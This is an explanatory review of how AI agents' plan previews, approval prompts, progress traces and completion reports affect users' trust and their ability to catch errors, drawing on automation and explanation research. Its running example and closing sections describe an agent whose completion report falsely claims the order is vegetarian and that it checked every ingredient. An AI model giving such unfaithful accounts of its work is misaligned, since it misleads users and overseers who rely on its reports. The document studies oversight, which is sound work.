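# Transparency and explanation before action in AI agents: what users need to see and whether it builds warranted trust

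## What an agent shows its user, and what makes trust in it warranted

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account, a folder of files or a code editor. An agent can book a table at a restaurant, for example, as well as answer questions about restaurants as a chatbot does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, could change things on a computer as well as read them, needed little supervision and could handle loosely worded requests.

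AI agents are now consumer products. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers at no extra cost, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*.

People who give a task to an agent often do not watch it work. Most of what they know about the work comes from the interface, which may show them a plan, a request for permission, a view of the work in progress or a report at the end. Some of these displays may help people accept good work and catch bad work, while others may only raise their trust without giving them a better reason for it. Telling the two apart requires careful definitions and measurement.

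### From request to report

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes the sample request "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". Suppose a user asks for this and adds that the groceries must arrive by Saturday morning and that one guest is a vegetarian.

Before it starts, the agent may show a plan preview, a list of intended steps that the user may be able to edit. Here the steps might be to choose a menu, find a shop that delivers on Saturday, fill the basket and pay. The interface in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) let users add, delete, reword or split steps before the agent turned each one into an action. A preview lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts. But even if "fill the basket" is the right step, the agent may still choose the wrong items.

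An approval prompt comes later, just before a particular action, and asks the user for permission to take it. To approve a purchase through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Products differ a good deal in when they ask for approval. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying, and coding agents that asked before editing a file or running a command.

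Users can infer little from the absence of a permission prompt. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it worked in. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking because an automatic reviewer had approved the action, and the interface did not show this.

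Prompts also differ in what they contain. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four versions, from a short description of the action to a screen with its exact details, the user's original instruction and the relevant earlier steps. The shortest prompt for the breakfast would be a request to approve paying the grocer $58. A fuller one would repeat the words "one guest is a vegetarian" next to the list of items.

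While the agent works, the user may see a progress display with status lines, a live view of the screen, or the model's reasoning as it appears. Users of ChatGPT Agent could switch between viewing its reasoning and actions and viewing its virtual desktop, according to the AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent*. Users may also be able to intervene. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but two of the browser agents gave users no way to step in once the work had begun.

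The trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, with any reasoning text and screenshots. The same lines can be a progress display for a user watching live and a trace for someone who reads them an hour later, when it is too late to stop the payment but perhaps not too late to cancel the order. Ten of the 30 products provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six summarized the reasoning without the detailed record of tool use.

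The completion report comes last and is the agent's own statement of what it did and whether it succeeded. Suppose it reads: "Ordered ingredients for four, all vegetarian, arriving Saturday at 9." But the miso paste in the basket contains bonito, a dried fish. This is a silent defect, because the payment went through, the price was right, and nothing on the screen signals a problem. A declined card would be a visible failure, an error the user would notice without a special display. Displays can therefore help most with silent defects.

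The source of the text on the screen also matters, because the same model that did the shopping usually writes the plan, the reasoning text and the completion report. A log of tool calls can come from ordinary software around the model. Hossain and colleagues based their fullest prompt on such a log and left out the agent's description of its own actions. A plan, explanation or report is a faithful account if it matches what the agent did and why. The report about the breakfast is fluent and specific, but it is not faithful because one word is false.

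### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief about what the agent will do. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a payment or accepting a finished file. He and colleagues distinguish them because neither directly reflects the other. For example, a user in a hurry may approve a basket they have doubts about, while another may think highly of the agent but still read every label because the guest matters. Researchers call accepting wrong work overreliance, and rejecting or redoing correct work underreliance.

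There is less agreement on what to call the right kind of trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of "appropriate trust" and many related terms, including warranted, justified and meaningful trust. The oldest of these ideas is calibration, a match between how much people trust a system and how well it performs. But the two can match by luck, so it helps to ask where the trust came from.

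Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a person always trusts an AI model to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The person trusts the model with that contract if they believe the model can keep it and they accept the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it can in fact keep it. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when something else does.

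The idea of a contract suits agents because a single errand involves several contracts. The user may have good reason to trust the agent to stay within a budget but no reason to trust it to read ingredient lists.

Their main example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so the two often go together, but the interface does not make the model good. If a user's trust comes from the interface, a drop in the model's accuracy would not change it, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. Nothing goes wrong for the user while the model stays excellent, but with agents that may not be long, since vendors regularly replace the models underneath their products, and a user who trusted the look of the app will trust the next version just as much.

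Jacovi and colleagues turn the definition into a test. A researcher measures people's trust in a model, changes how good the model really is (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of the trust was warranted.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians used a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Their average trust rating fell appropriately but only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Both groups in the study used the declining system. Without a group whose AI stayed reliable for comparison, some of the drop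 in trust could be due to tiredness or waning enthusiasm.

Distrust is likewise warranted when the model's incapacity causes it. An interface that lowers trust by showing users that an agent is poor is useful, but a study that measures only whether a display raises trust would count it as a failure.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands how the model actually reached its result and finds that this matches their own idea of sound reasoning. Plan previews, visible reasoning and traces are meant to build intrinsic trust, but they can fail if the text does not reflect the real process or if the user lacks the knowledge to judge it. For example, someone who does not know that miso paste can contain fish will find "add miso paste to basket" perfectly sensible. Extrinsic trust is based on a track record, such as a series of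 past orders that turned out right, and is only as good as the checking behind that record. A user who has read "done" twenty times without ever opening the parcel has a record of what the agent reported, not of how well it performed.

On this account, trust also requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task with nothing at stake does not measure trust. Agent studies often use simulated tasks, as He and colleagues did with currency exchanges and credit card payments. This probably affects results on how much people trust a plan more than results on whether they can spot a bad one, although people with nothing to lose may also check plans less carefully.

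### How studies measure trust and reliance

The most direct way to measure trust is a questionnaire. He and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, the agent's reliability and competence, how understandable and predictable it was, its developers' intentions, and their overall trust in it. They also measured each person's tendency to trust automation in general so they could account for it in the analysis. Questionnaires measure how much people trust an agent, but not whether the agent deserves that trust.

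A per-task measure of calibrated trust adds that information. After each task the researchers ask whether the participant trusts the result, yes or no, and compare the answer with the truth:

calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusts a right result or distrusts a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

The average over many tasks is the share of cases in which trust was appropriate. This share depends heavily on what counts as correct. In their 248-person experiment on plans, He and colleagues had experts grade each plan from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as correct, so participants lost the point if they trusted a plan that covered the whole task but lacked one detail.

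Studies of approval prompts measure users' behaviour. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful proposals that users approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals they approve. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because an interface that made users reject everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero but would be useless.

The Brier score is a common measure for confidence. The participant states a probability *p* that their decision is right, the outcome *o* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was not, and the score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all decisions. Lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score improves with better calibration, but also with more correct decisions. A user who is right 80% of the time and always says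 "80%" scores 0.16, while one who is right 92% of the time and always says "92%" scores about 0.07, even though both are perfectly calibrated. A lower Brier score under a new display therefore does not prove that people have become better at judging how likely they are to be right.

The remaining measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people detect a faint signal in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for people who oversee AI, because it separates how well someone can detect errors from how inclined they are to report them.

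The idea is that each proposal gives the user an impression of how good it looks. Good proposals look better than bad ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The user approves whatever looks better than some threshold. Let *H* be the acceptance rate for good work and *F* the acceptance rate for bad work. Then discrimination, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

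where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations: *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. In words, *d′* is the distance between how good work and bad work look to the user. If it is zero, the user accepts both at the same rate, and their acceptance has nothing to do with quality. The threshold is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A negative *c* means that the user is inclined to accept proposals, and a positive *c* means that the user is inclined to reject them. Some writers treat the error as the signal, so that a "hit" is a caught error. This leaves *d′* unchanged and flips the sign of *c*. If a user approves all 80 good proposals, the approval rate is 1 and its *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds one half to the count and one to the total, giving 80.5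 out of 81.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these formulas to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, in which people judged things like skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews with advice from an AI. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% where it was wrong. These pooled rates correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.43 and a general reluctance to change one's mind. That reluctance may not carry over to agents, because the people in these datasets had their own view before the AI gave its answer, while someone who delegates shopping to an agent generally hasn't already decided what to buy.

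### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the results of these measures can differ. An agent makes 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad. Three groups of users, each with a different display, decide which to approve. Approving a bad proposal loses 10 points and rejecting a good one loses 1, which roughly represents the trouble of doing the job by hand.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
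|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals approved (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| Bad proposals approved (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Legitimate approval rate, *H* | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe approval rate, *F* | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 80% | 92% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.93 | 0.80 | 2.49 |
| Threshold, *c* | −0.21 | −1.24 | −0.40 |
| Total cost | 100 | 164 | 44 |

For display A, *z*(0.75) is 0.67 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25, so *d′* is about 0.93. The total loss is 8 × 10 for bad approvals plus 20 × 1 for good proposals that users rejected, or 100.

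Suppose a company replaces A with B. Users now approve 92 proposals out of 100, up from 68, and a trust questionnaire would very likely show higher trust. Accuracy rises by eight points. If people say they trust what they approve, the per-task measure of calibrated trust rises by the same amount, because it is then the same calculation as accuracy. But *d′* falls, and losses grow by nearly two thirds.

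This happens because four out of five proposals are good, so a user who approved everything without looking would be right 80% of the time, the same accuracy as display B. Lenient users score well on accuracy whenever most of the work is good, as it is with a capable agent. Moving from display A to B led to 16 more approvals of good proposals and 8 more of bad ones. That is a fair trade only if approving a bad proposal does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a good one, which might be true for a grocery order but surely isn't for a bank transfer or a deleted folder.

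A user who rejected all 100 proposals would lose 80, which is less than the cost row shows for users of display A or B. At these costs, users of either display would do better to switch the agent off and do the work themselves, and the agent is worth having only with display C.

Could the users of A simply be more careful? To some extent. With error costs like these, the best policy is to approve a proposal only if its appearance is sufficiently more typical of good work than of bad. The required ratio is the number of bad proposals per good one times the relative cost of the two mistakes:

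(20 / 80) × (10 / 1) = 2.5.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as setting this kind of threshold too leniently for the stakes. If users moved to the ideal threshold but their ability to tell good work from bad stayed the same, their losses would fall from 100 to about 71 with display A and from 44 to about 26 with display C. A warning in red letters may well shift users' threshold, but to reduce losses from 71 to 26, they also need to see something that looks different when the work is bad, such as the miso paste's ingredient list next to the word "vegetarian".

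The table leaves out the verification cost, which is the time and effort a user spends to find out whether the work is right. Display C saves 56 over display A across 100 proposals, so it is better overall as long as the extra checking costs less than 0.56 per proposal. Some checks are not worth making. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), a study of AI models that must decide when to rely on partners, gives a case in which six of the seven models tested bought a test that costs 0.30 and lowers the expected loss by only 0.046.

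People with a long queue of prompts are more likely to err in the opposite direction. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent permission requests wear users down until they ignore warnings or grant too much. Approval fatigue is this habit of approving without reading after many similar prompts. It would undo the advantage of display C, because a user who no longer reads the screen approves good and bad proposals at the same rate, so *d′* drops to zero.

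## What theory and earlier automation research predict

Operators of ships, aircraft and factories neglected their displays long before AI agents existed. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use both cases in *Trust in automation* (2004) to introduce their review of why people rely on machines too much or too little. Research on AI agents takes much of its theory from this work.

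### What people base their trust on

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. For the breakfast order, performance information would be the share of the agent's past grocery orders that were correct. Process information would be the rule it used to decide that a product was vegetarian. Purpose information might be a statement that the vendor did not design the shopping feature for medical diets.

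Plan previews, visible reasoning and traces all supply process information. They don't normally show how often the agent gets this kind of order right, although Lee and See's main recommendations include showing past performance and how it depends on the situation.

They also separate three ways in which trust can fail to match a system's ability. Poor calibration means that trust is too high or too low overall. Poor resolution means that large differences in ability produce only small differences in trust, as with the physicians whose trust barely fell while their diagnostic AI got worse. Poor specificity means that people trust the whole system equally when they should trust it more for some functions, or at some moments, than others. Operators in process-control experiments avoided this last problem, since a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers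 that worked independently. An agent's functions are harder to tell apart, because the user sees its work on the budget, the delivery date and the ingredient lists in the same chat window.

Operators tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, and to leave it running when they don't. In one study of a navigation aid, its errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. If the same holds for agents, people will rely on them most in the areas they know least about, where they are also least able to check the agent's work.

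Some influences on trust are unrelated to a system's ability. Lee and See describe studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout and formal photographs made websites or articles more credible. More realistic images led people to rely more on a target-detection aid, and pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A live view of an agent's browser is also concrete and detailed, so it might raise trust for the same reason. Separately, people may rate work more highly when they can see effort going into it. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

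### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is the failure to monitor automation that usually works. Lee and See describe experiments on it from the 1990s. People who had other tasks alongside a highly reliable automated system were poor at detecting its failures, while people whose only job was to watch the automation detected almost all of them. The researchers suspected that inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults might explain this, so they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and got the same results.

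This finding is a concern for agents, since people delegate tasks largely so they can do something else. One remedy that worked in a flight simulation was to give participants manual control of the monitoring task for ten minutes, which substantially improved their detection of later failures. Users of agents might similarly place an occasional order by hand, though they would lose some of the convenience.

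Automation bias is a related tendency to rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong. A user makes an error of omission if they never open the basket because the completion report mentions no problem. They make an error of commission if they see "bonito" on the label but approve anyway, assuming the agent must have checked.

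Lee and See describe a feedback loop between trust and monitoring. Operators with high trust in automation monitor it less, so they see fewer faults and their trust keeps growing. Distrust also sustains itself, because operators who switch to manual control can no longer observe the automation. This may be why their trust does not fully recover when the automation improves.

Lee and See also mention a more charitable reading of complacency, which is that an operator who checks only occasionally may be sensibly balancing the effort of monitoring against the rarity of failures. Training and warnings should help if complacency is a lapse, but if it is a reasonable response to that effort, designers will get further by making monitoring easier.

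### The three-level transparency model

Chen and colleagues, working for the US Army, turned these ideas into a specification for what a display should contain. They started from situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley had divided in 1995 into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Their model asks for similar information about an intelligent agent:

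- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and what it is uncertain about.

For the breakfast order, level 1 might be "buying white miso from the second shop", level 2 "the first shop does not deliver on Saturday", and level 3 "should arrive by 9, but the ingredient list was missing". Only level 3 gives the user a reason to check the miso.

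A good display need not have all three levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, and more information can mean more work. Chen and colleagues predict that transparency will lead people to accept more of an agent's good recommendations and reject more of its bad ones. They state that they do not expect it to raise trust, which should fall if the display makes clear that an agent is unreliable.

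Their table of possible outcomes includes the case where an operator rightly rejects a bad recommendation but replaces it with something that is also wrong. A simple count of approvals would miss this case.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. The agent's recommendation was wrong for three missions in each block because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

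The sparsest display showed only the plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasoning about speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, in text and as a wheel-shaped graphic. The fullest also showed uncertainties, such as the possible effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department. The *d′* values below are calculated from those pooled rates.

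| | Plan only | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |

These results are close to what Chen and colleagues hoped for. Participants became much better at telling good recommendations from bad, with no increase in workload or response time. Showing the agent's reasoning helped them judge both kinds of recommendation, while showing its uncertainty helped almost only with the bad ones.

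The trust results are harder to interpret. Participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the sparsest, even though the agent was wrong equally often with both. A change in trustworthiness, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, therefore cannot have caused the increase. Participants may reasonably have felt safer because they could catch the agent's mistakes, but a trust questionnaire does not distinguish this from their being impressed by the graphics.

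The experiment was also unusually favorable to transparency. The agent's errors came from information outside its plan, and participants received relevant intelligence messages themselves, which could help them notice what the agent's reasoning had missed. A user who doesn't know that miso paste can contain fish would be less likely to notice that an agent had overlooked it.

In another experiment in Bhaskara's review, participants guided a convoy with the help of an agent that suggested route changes. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the message included a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but this improvement disappeared when the message also included the time of the report. Average trust differed little between displays, but it was lowest with the one that led to the fewest wrong acceptances, so a designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings would have chosen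 a less effective one.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later study with a similar vehicle task, found that a fuller display led people to accept more of a recommender's right recommendations but not to reject more of its wrong ones. In the study, 131 students each completed 200 missions with a recommender that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display had bar graphs showing how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If it had overlooked rain on the route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive participant could find the error. With this display, participants also decided faster and reported higher trust. They became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (a higher *d′*), but also more inclined to agree with the recommender in general.

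In the same experiment, some participants also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, and overall accuracy did not improve. In signal detection terms, the label shifted their threshold for accepting a recommendation without improving their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

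The paper describes an earlier experiment that may explain why the bar graphs did not help people catch errors. A fuller display helped participants reject the automation's wrong advice when they knew the automation was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. The experimenters suspected that participants in the second case had not examined the display closely. Users of capable agents are likely to be in that second situation.

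Pooled analyses disagree about whether transparency improves performance. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found no gain in accuracy from fuller displays in two new studies, but pooling all the group's work on the vehicle task showed greater accuracy, faster decisions and higher trust. That pooled result rests on one group and one kind of task, while Rajabiyazdi's average combines different displays and tasks. Both could be right, because "transparency" covers displays as different as a bar graph that exposes a missing factor and a timestamp that confuses people.

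Tatasciore and colleagues also let participants choose how much to see. Participants opened the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. The riskiness of the decision did not affect how often they opened it. If an agent interface hides details behind a button, users may therefore skip them when approving a large payment that looks like an easy decision. Letting participants choose did not improve their accuracy either. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), which reports a related experiment, found that feedback intended to help people calibrate their trust also did not improve accuracy.

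### Explanations of AI advice

Around 2020, researchers in human-computer interaction were running similar experiments with machine learning systems that advised people on ordinary decisions, and many expected explanations to help people combine their own judgment with the AI's. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by having people judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could in principle correct the other's mistakes. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

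An explanation of this sort might highlight the words in a review that favoured the AI's answer. A mixed review contains both praise and complaint, so such words are usually there even when the answer is wrong. Readers have to find the evidence against the answer themselves, because only the evidence for it is highlighted.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested changes to when people see an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make a meal healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. In some versions, they had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt the quick habit of agreeing. Participants followed wrong advice less often with them than with ordinary explanations, though overreliance did not disappear. Participants gave the lowest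 ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to remove those designs. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The most direct of these designs seems hard to apply to agents. Users can choose an ingredient in a few seconds before seeing the AI's suggestion, but choosing a whole shopping basket before seeing the agent's would mean doing the agent's task themselves. A less demanding version would ask the user to state one requirement in advance, such as "no fish products".

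*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis of the period, covered 106 experiments. It compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though it beat people working without AI. These losses tended to occur on decisions, and the combination tended to do better on tasks where people created something. When the AI alone outperformed the human alone, the combination did worse than the AI. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference.

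The experiments in that synthesis predate today's agents, so its averages are not forecasts for them. But the pattern is relevant to approval prompts, where the user accepts or rejects the work of a system that may be better at the task. The user's corrections can make that work worse as well as better. A prompt is useful only if it lets the user contribute something, such as knowledge of who is coming to breakfast.

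More recent studies do not show that explanations alone lead to better reliance. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites work on language models in which explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources they could check reduced reliance on the wrong ones. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes a study in which 227 single people used a dating site that promised five top matches and delivered two, five or ten. A simple explanation raised trust when the site delivered ten, but people needed a more detailed one when it delivered two. The researchers had invented the site and its algorithm, so the trust cannot have come from how well the algorithm matched people. The study shows when people want an explanation and how easily one can produce unwarranted trust.

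### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose, at least roughly, whether to engage with an explanation, which could help explain these mixed results. A person can accept the AI's answer blindly, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Each option takes some effort and has some chance of a good result. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking more attractive than the other two options.

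A small calculation shows how this works for the breakfast order. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*. Doing the shopping by hand costs *D*, checking the basket costs *v*, and a wrong order that goes through costs *L*. If checking always reveals an error, and the user then shops by hand, the expected costs are:

- accept blindly: (1 − *p*)*L*
- do it by hand: *D*
- check: *v* + (1 − *p*)*D*

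Checking is better than accepting the result blindly when *v* < (1 − *p*)(*L* − *D*), and better than doing the job by hand when *v* < *pD*.

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, shopping by hand takes 30 minutes, and a spoiled breakfast is as bad as losing two hours. A user who accepts the agent's choice without checking then loses 12 minutes on average. Checking takes *v* minutes, plus an average of 3 minutes for shopping by hand when the agent is wrong, so it is worthwhile if *v* is less than 9. A user who ignores a trace that takes 15 minutes to read is therefore behaving sensibly. An ingredient list next to the word "vegetarian" might take one minute to check, for an average total of 4 minutes.

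If the agent improves to 99%, the limit falls from 9 minutes to 54 seconds. The better the agent, the quicker a check must be to justify making it. This illustrates the charitable reading of complacency, that people skip checks that aren't worth their time. It also suggests that a long trace may become less useful as agents become more capable, even if the trace itself doesn't change.

Users rarely catch every error when they check. If they catch only a fraction *q* of the errors, the first condition becomes *v* < *q*(1 − *p*)(*L* − *D*), so a check that finds half of them is worth at most 4.5 minutes in the original example. If an explanation makes a wrong order look as reasonable as a right one, *q* is zero and the explanation is not worth reading.

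Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard. They made little difference when the mazes were easy, as expected if people could already check the answer at a glance. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less, and people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. A maze is a favourable case because anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it hits a wall. Few explanations of a shopping decision or a code change are as easy to check.

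The account also fits a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues in which 26 researchers edited scholarly text written by a language model. The study's interface broke the model's answers into separate claims and matched each one to evidence in the source papers. It significantly lowered participants' trust compared with ordinary citations, but they relied on the model's text about as much. They appreciated the detail, but it cluttered the screen and they were short of time. The interface gave them reasons for doubt without making it much easier to act on them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much participants changed the text, which does not show whether the passages they left alone were wrong.

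One weakness of the cost-benefit account is that people act on their beliefs about costs and probabilities, which may be wrong. A user who has never discovered a silent defect will overestimate the agent's reliability and see even less reason to check. The loop that Lee and See describe can therefore lead to too little checking even when each decision looks reasonable to the person making it.

### What changes when the system acts

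People can judge advice without following it. Lee and See point out that operators can compare an information display with the raw data even when they are not relying on it, but can observe automation that carries out actions only while they let it run. Learning what an agent can do therefore exposes users to its mistakes. A plan preview reduces this risk by giving the user something to judge beforehand, but it cannot show what the agent will do if an item it was asked to buy is out of stock.

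An agent's mistakes can also be permanent. Participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment learned after every mission whether the recommender had been right, and a wrong choice had minor consequences. An agent may send an email or delete a folder by mistake, and its user may not find out for days, if ever. Permanent mistakes raise *L* in the cost-benefit account, so checking before the action is worth more. But without prompt feedback the user overestimates *p*, which makes checking seem less worthwhile.

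Errors also build up. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. A user who catches and repairs half of the errors as they happen raises this to 60%, but has to check all 20 steps, any of which may look trivial. Early errors can be the hardest to see, since every later step may follow sensibly from them.

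Correcting a bad recommendation is also harder with an agent. In the vehicle experiments, a participant who rejected plan A automatically chose plan B. Someone who rejects an agent's basket has no ready alternative, so they may override a bad recommendation and still get it wrong, which is one of the outcomes in Chen and colleagues' table.

Finally, the information on those earlier displays was reliable. Bhaskara notes that the transparency information in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. In the 2024 experiment, the graphs reproduced the recommender's own calculation, so a mistake in the calculation was visible on the screen. An AI agent usually writes its own explanation, and nothing guarantees that the text comes from the process that chose the action, so a model that overlooked the bonito can still write that it checked every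 ingredient.

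## What users say they want to see

In the automation experiments, researchers chose the displays and measured what people did with them. Designers of agent interfaces often start by asking users what they want to see. Users mostly agree that an agent should ask before doing something it cannot undo, but they disagree about almost everything else.

### Permission for actions that cannot be undone

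Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied these preferences at Apple in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. They reviewed nine agents, interviewed eight practitioners in design and AI, and then held sessions with 20 Apple employees. Each participant typed requests to a browser agent simulated by a researcher, who moved the mouse from another room (the Wizard of Oz method). Half the participants booked a holiday home and half shopped for Apple devices. On one task the researcher pretended to be stuck in a loop, and on another chose the wrong dates or the wrong warranty without showing any sign of a problem.

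Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before an irreversible step, such as a purchase they could not cancel. They also wanted it to ask before contacting another person, and one found it "a bit scary" when the agent was about to connect them to customer service. They disagreed about smaller steps. One wanted to hear nothing until the final click, even while the agent logged in and added a payment method. Another wanted the plan to flag every login, payment and change to personal information for approval. A third thought people would happily let an agent buy pizza once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over larger sums.

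Users also disagreed about what the agent should do when a request had several possible meanings, such as a trip to "Springfield". Some wanted it to guess if the options were similar, or to use what it knew about the user. Others wanted it to stop and ask, because a wrong guess might take them to one product without their learning that the other existed. They could not catch that error by checking the page the agent had opened.

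Software practitioners also think about consequences when they decide what to allow. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. About three quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything.

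Users considered both the type of action and whether it could be undone. Deleting a file that has a backup is very different from making an irreversible system change. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of code, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, but their study did not test such a prompt.

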